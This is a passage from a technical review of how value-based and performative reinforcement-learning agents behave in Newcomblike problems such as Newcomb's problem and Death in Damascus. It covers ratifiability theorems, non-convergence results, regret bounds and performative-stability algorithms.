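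In a fixed MDP, a policy that meets this condition in every state satisfies the optimality equation, so it is optimal. In a Newcomblike process, a policy can meet the condition without being optimal, or be optimal without meeting it, because q_π values each action with the environment's response held fixed, while changing the policy would also change the response.

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues covers value-based agents, which estimate the value of each action and choose actions based on these estimates. It makes two assumptions:

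- The probability that the agent takes an action whose estimate is within any given distance of the highest tends to 1.
- If the policy converges to some π, the estimates converge to q_π.

If such an agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable on every state that the agent visits infinitely often. To see why, suppose the limit took an inferior action 30% of the time. The agent's estimates would eventually reflect that this action is inferior, and the agent would stop taking it, so the policy could not have converged to that limit.

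Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the second assumption in every continuous process if the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, explores infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates. The theorem also applies to neural networks whose estimates become accurate in the same sense.

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. A discontinuous process may have none. Suppose an enemy waits in whichever of two cities the agent is more likely to visit, and in the first city if both are equally likely. Whatever the agent's probabilities are, one city is safe and the other is not, so a ratifiable policy would have to go to the safe city with certainty, but then the enemy would be waiting there.

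### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Someone who can predict the player's policy has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Bell and colleagues use smaller rewards and let the prediction match the agent's probabilities. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so the expected rewards are

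- 10p for taking one box, and
- 5 + 10p for taking both.

Taking both is always better by 5, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is p = 0, with a reward of 5. But the policy as a whole earns

p·10p + (1 − p)·(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1, with a reward of 10. An agent that settles on a ratifiable policy therefore loses 5 per step, or 50,000 over 10,000 steps.

An agent that starts by taking one box with probability p = 1/2 estimates that taking one box earns 5 and taking both earns 10, so it shifts towards taking both. At p = 0.1 the estimates are 1 and 6, still 5 apart. Each shift looks like an improvement to the agent, even though its average reward falls from 7.5 to 5.5.

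The theorem covers only agents whose policy converges, and not every agent that keeps exploring ends up earning only 5 per step. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 estimates each action's value by its average past reward, and starts by taking one box. It earns about 10 per step. When it tries both boxes, it gets 15, so it switches. The predictor now expects it to take both, and it gets only 5. After one or two steps like this, the average for taking both boxes falls below the average for taking one, and the agent switches back. It keeps switching briefly in this way, so its policy never converges, but it earns about 9.9 per step. If the same agent starts by taking both boxes, it usually continues to do so, because it finds nothing when it occasionally tries one box, and it earns about 5 per step.

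An agent that stops exploring can also settle on taking one box. Bell and colleagues show that if the agent's value estimates become accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, a limit policy must still be **weakly ratifiable**, meaning that all the actions the policy takes in a state have the same q_π. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always taking one box.

### Death in Damascus

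In a second problem, Death will come tomorrow to either Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent dies if it is in the same city. Death can predict the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Surviving earns 10 and dying earns 0. (The agent can play again the next day, so dying is not a trap.)

If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, staying earns 10(1 − p) and leaving earns 10p. The policy therefore earns 20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 5. In this case, the best policy is also the only ratifiable one.

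An ε-greedy agent can't mix evenly between the two cities unless ε is 1/2, because it always takes one action with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.2 per step. The city it favours gives almost no reward, while the other gives about 10 whenever the agent tries it, so the agent keeps switching which city it favours. As ε shrinks, its expected reward tends to 0.

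Visiting both cities equally often does not help by itself. An agent that goes to Damascus on even days and Aleppo on odd days visits each city as often in the long run as one that tosses a fair coin, but Death can predict where it will be every day. In a fixed bandit, only the frequencies of the agent's choices would matter.

Bell and colleagues also study an asymmetric version in which dying in Aleppo earns 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability x, then Damascus earns 10x and Aleppo earns 10 − 5x. Both earn 6.67 at x = 2/3, which is also where the policy's total reward, 20x − 15x², peaks.

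The table compares these problems with two others from the same paper.

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Their rewards | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | each city with probability 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo 2/3, Damascus 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Coordination game | always a, always b, or a 1/3 and b 2/3 | 2, 1 or 0.67 | 2 |
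| Penalty for uneven mixing | always the first action | −24 | 0.50 |

In the coordination game, an opponent draws its action from the same policy as the agent. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. An agent that mostly plays b is unlikely to discover that a is better, because the opponent mostly plays b too.

In the last problem, the first action always earns 1 more than the second, but the reward for either action is reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of choosing the first action. The best policy has p = 0.505. The two actions have different values under this policy, so it is not even weakly ratifiable. An agent that chooses actions by their values moves towards p = 1, where it earns 1 − 25 = −24.

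### Why some agents never settle

A softmax agent can mix its actions in any proportion. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is its estimate of the action's value and the temperature β falls towards zero. The agent goes to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is higher by β·ln 2, so the difference must shrink as β falls to maintain that ratio.

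Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents in the asymmetric problem with temperatures of n^(−k) at step n. They ran 20,000 simulations for most values of k, and 510,000 for each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as converging if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. Always going to Aleppo would bring the estimate to 5, and the ratifiable mix brings it to 6.67. The agents converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough. The plot of convergence rate against k has a kink at k = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues consider genuine. This may be because random errors in an average shrink like n^(−1/2). If the temperature falls faster than that, small errors can make the agent choose one city almost every time.

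Slow cooling isn't always enough. In the Repellor Problem there are three actions, and the expected reward of action i is

π(i + 1) + 4·13³·π(i)·(π(1) − 1/4)·(π(2) − 1/4)·(π(3) − 1/4),

where action 1 follows action 3. The second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4.

The only ratifiable policy takes each action with probability 1/3 and earns 2.03. If the probabilities are instead 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the actions earn 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, so the agent takes the first one even more often and moves further from even mixing. When the policy is far from even mixing, only the first term remains. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the third action earns 0.6 and the others earn 0.2, so the agent turns to the third action, then to the second, and then back to the first.

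Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely does not converge here if the agent explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and becomes ever more sensitive to differences between its estimates, as a softmax agent does when its temperature tends to zero. They also assume that the rewards are random in a way that keeps the estimates from ever being exactly equal.

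### When settling would be worse

The Repellor Problem is artificial, so Bell and colleagues turned to a more familiar game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent again draws its action from the agent's policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. They conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game, and five simulated runs with a temperature of 1/log t support this.

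The ratifiable policy is to play each action a third of the time. Every action then wins, draws and loses equally often and earns (1 − 10)/3 = −3 on average. Always playing rock would draw every time and earn 0, the best possible reward. But this policy is not ratifiable, because an agent that always plays rock could win by playing paper once.

An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 earns about −0.09 per step, because it nearly always favours one action and draws. It never settles, since the action that beats the one it favours soon has a higher estimated value. In the simulations, such agents kept switching actions, staying with each one longer than the last. Bell and colleagues believe that even the long-run frequencies of the actions don't converge, but this is also unproved. If they are right, the agent earns nearly 3 more per step by failing to converge than it would with the ratifiable policy.

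Bell and colleagues prove some limits on the action frequencies in single-state problems for agents that become almost deterministic. If the frequencies converge and several of them are positive, the corresponding actions must all earn the same reward when each is played exclusively. For each of these actions, there must also be another that looks at least as good when the agent tries it occasionally, or the agent would have no reason to switch. Rock, paper and scissors meet both conditions, so the theorem does not show whether their frequencies converge.

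### Do regret bounds assume convergence?

The proofs of classical regret bounds don't support the closing remark in Aryal and colleagues' paper that these bounds presuppose that a classical agent can converge to a ratifiable policy. The UCRL2 proof adds up the losses in each phase without requiring the policies of different phases to approach a limit. It does assume that the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem they change with the policy, so data from one phase can be misleading in the next.

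Regret bounds for adversarial bandit algorithms assume even less about the environment. They allow the rewards to change at every step in response to the agent's current action probabilities, as long as the rewards don't depend on which action it then draws. The bounds therefore hold in both Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. They compare the agent's total reward with that of the best single action in hindsight, holding fixed the rewards that each action would have earned at every step.

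In Newcomb's problem, taking one box always loses 5 against this benchmark. If regret over 10,000 steps is at most 15·√(2 × 10,000), or about 2,100, the agent can take one box at most about 420 times on average. To satisfy the bound, it must therefore take both boxes on most steps, which is the worse policy and limits its average reward to about 5.2.

In Death in Damascus, the two cities always pay 10 in total, so in hindsight at least one of them would have paid an average of 5 or more. With rewards up to 10, the agent's regret is at most about 1,400. It therefore earns at least 4.86 per step, far more than the ε-greedy agent, whether or not its policy converges. (Both calculations ignore constants.)

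In some environments, such as Newcomb's problem, a value-based agent that converges may converge only to a policy with linear regret against the best policy. No bound can therefore guarantee sublinear regret against the best policy for all such agents in all environments.

Infra-Bayesian regret doesn't solve this automatically. Suppose a hypothesis places no constraint on the predictor's behaviour. Taking one box then guarantees 0 and taking both guarantees 5, so the maximin value is 5 and an agent that always takes both has no regret. For a regret bound to require more than 5, the hypothesis must describe how the prediction depends on the policy.

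Aryal and colleagues gave their agent such a description. In their version, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. A predictor with accuracy c predicts this with probability p·(2c − 1) + 1 − c, so a policy earns

10·(p·(2c − 1) + 1 − c) + 1 − p.

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, if the predictor's accuracy c is above 0.55. With a perfect predictor, taking one box yields 10 and taking both yields 1. The agent used the expected payoff formula to compare a list of policies, and it chose the best one at every level of accuracy.

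The agent knew both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its beliefs never changed, so, as Aryal and colleagues write, there was nothing to learn. Because there was also no uncertainty, considering the worst case made no difference, and any agent that evaluated whole policies with the same formula would have made the same choices. They report that the method also finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game. The experiment shows the benefit of evaluating policies instead of actions, but it doesn't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can learn how a predictor works.

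A simple learner can also evaluate policies by treating the 11 values p = 0, 0.1, …, 1 as the arms of a bandit, choosing one at each step and letting the predictor respond to it. Each arm has a fixed expected reward, so an ordinary bandit bound applies, with the best of the 11 policies as the benchmark. In the asymmetric problem, the closest value to 2/3 is 0.7, which earns 6.65 instead of 6.67. But the number of arms grows exponentially with the number of states, and ten states with 11 options each give about 26 billion policies. The method also fails if the predictor responds to how the learner chooses among the arms rather than to the chosen arm.

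### Retraining until the policy is stable

Research on performative reinforcement learning covers the same kind of environment, but usually in cases where a company retrains its policy after each deployment. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment its deployment produces, with that environment held fixed. A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state meets this definition.

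Repeated retraining works as follows:

1. Deploy a policy and let the environment respond.
2. Work out the best policy for the environment as it now is.
3. Deploy that policy and repeat.

In Death in Damascus, this procedure keeps switching between the two cities. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared discounted times the agent spends on each action in each state. The penalty discourages the agent from concentrating its time on a few actions.

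With the penalty, retraining in Death in Damascus changes the probability of staying from p to

1/2 − (10/λ)·(p − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. If λ is 20, the distance from 1/2 halves each time, so a policy that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. If λ is 5, the distance doubles until the policy jumps between 0 and 1 again.

The general theorem assumes that the environment has limited sensitivity. When the time spent on different actions changes by some amount, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that amount and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. Retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized reward if

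λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

This result covers agents that solve each new environment exactly. Under further conditions, Mandal and colleagues prove similar results for agents that take only one gradient step per deployment and for agents that work from a limited sample.

In Death in Damascus, the theorem's penalty is 24 times as large as necessary. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty λ of about 2 million. The total discounted reward is at most 10, so the agent would optimize almost entirely for spreading out its actions.

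Even a useful penalty changes the solution. In the asymmetric problem with λ = 20, retraining converges to a policy of going to Aleppo 55% of the time instead of 67%, and the reward is 6.45 instead of 6.67.

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a grid where one agent steers an actor and other agents can overrule it. The other agents responded to each new policy with a softmax rule. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle if their response was too abrupt. With a more gradual response, it settled only if λ was large enough.

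*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) extends the convergence result to MDPs described by a limited number of features. The bound depends on the number of features, so the number of states can be infinite. The result for learning from samples also assumes that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

### Stability without a sensitivity assumption

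Limited sensitivity is hard to verify, and it can fail when other agents suddenly switch to a new best response. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption and looks for a stable mixture of policies instead of a single one. The agent draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy.

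Whether a learning agent settles on a stable policy depends on how one measures the gain from a different policy. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single other policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if changing the actions brings no gain when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it. A mixture can therefore be locally stable even if another policy would earn much more by going to rarely visited states.

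The Hedge algorithm gradually shifts probability in each state towards actions with higher values, and it achieves local stability for every environment of this kind. After T deployments, the remaining gain is of order √(S·ln A/T)/(1 − γ)². Mandal also constructs an environment where exact local stability is possible but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

To get close to global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities vary by at most ε_P across policies, although they may jump within that range. A version of Hedge then converges to within a gap of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. When the agent learns only from its own trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order γε_P/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, these gaps are 9 and 0.09, ignoring constants. Since the total reward is at most 10, the first guarantee is nearly useless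 here, and the best achievable gap may be a hundred times smaller.

### Aiming for the best policy directly

A stable policy can earn less than the best policy, as Mandal and colleagues show with a single-state example. If the agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, a earns 1/2 − kθ and b earns 1/2 + kθ, where k is a positive number below 1/4. The only stable policy is θ = 0, which earns 1/2 per step. The expected reward per step is 1/2 + kθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 1/4. For k = 0.2, the best policy earns 0.525 per step, so the stable policy earns 250 less over 10,000 steps.

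*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proposes an algorithm that aims for the best policy. It deploys pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions, compares their rewards, and moves towards those that earn more. The environment responds to each trial policy, so the rewards include the effect of that response. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if p is the probability of taking one box, p = 0.4 earns 7 and p = 0.6 earns 8, so the agent would learn to take one box more often. An agent that compares the two actions at p = 0.5 learns to take both boxes more often.

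Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy to any desired accuracy under the following assumptions:

- The rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy, with limited sensitivity.
- Every policy visits every state at least some minimum share of the time.
- The objective includes a bonus for random behaviour that is large enough to outweigh the environment's response.

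The "best policy" is the best one for the objective that includes the bonus. Without a large enough bonus, the algorithm still finds a policy that small changes do not improve, but a very different policy might be better.

The number of trial policies grows as 1/accuracy⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 10,000 trials, or 27 years for a company that deploys one policy per day, and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 100 million trials. In Chen and Huang's simulation, their algorithm earned more than repeated retraining, both with and without the bonus.

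Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Performative Policy Gradient*. One of their examples is a bank whose lending decisions affect the average credit score of later applicants. An ordinary policy gradient measures how the bank's income changes with its approval rule if the applicants stay the same. Their algorithm, PePG, adds one term for the policy's effect on rewards and another for its effect on transitions.

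The paper's abstract claims convergence to the best policy, but the theorem is weaker. For softmax policies and particular forms of rewards and transitions, it guarantees a total discounted reward within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so every policy meets this guarantee. The evidence for PePG is mainly experimental. In standard test environments, it earned considerably more reward than two retraining methods that aim for stability.

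### Several agents that learn at once

An environment often changes because other agents in it are also learning. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε this way.

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents in an infinitely repeated game converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual policies a positive prior probability. This assumption, known as a grain of truth, is a form of realizability. It is hard to satisfy because an agent's best policy depends on its prior, so a class of policies must contain the best policies for priors over that same class.

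*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs such a class, which contains all computable policies as well as Bayes-optimal ones. In an unknown game, Bayes-optimal agents can again stop exploring too soon, but agents that use Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε > 0, in any unknown computable multi-agent environment.

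*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) illustrates this kind of convergence with a small simulation in which two Thompson samplers play matching pennies, the coin game from the previous section. Their policies adapt to each other and approach the only equilibrium, in which each plays heads half the time.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) states that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling. The newer paper proves that there are Thompson sampling strategies that work in every computable game and that a computer can approximate ever more closely. With these strategies, the probability that an agent's current policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1 for each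 agent.

An agent that satisfies this theorem can still keep changing its policy forever, as long as it nearly always switches between policies that are almost equally good responses. The theorem gives no rate. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome for everyone. In Leike's example, two Bayesian agents that can cooperate or defect either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

The theorem also doesn't cover the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which knows the agent's policy before the first move. The agents in these games observe and respond to one another's past actions, and they have to learn the policies behind them.
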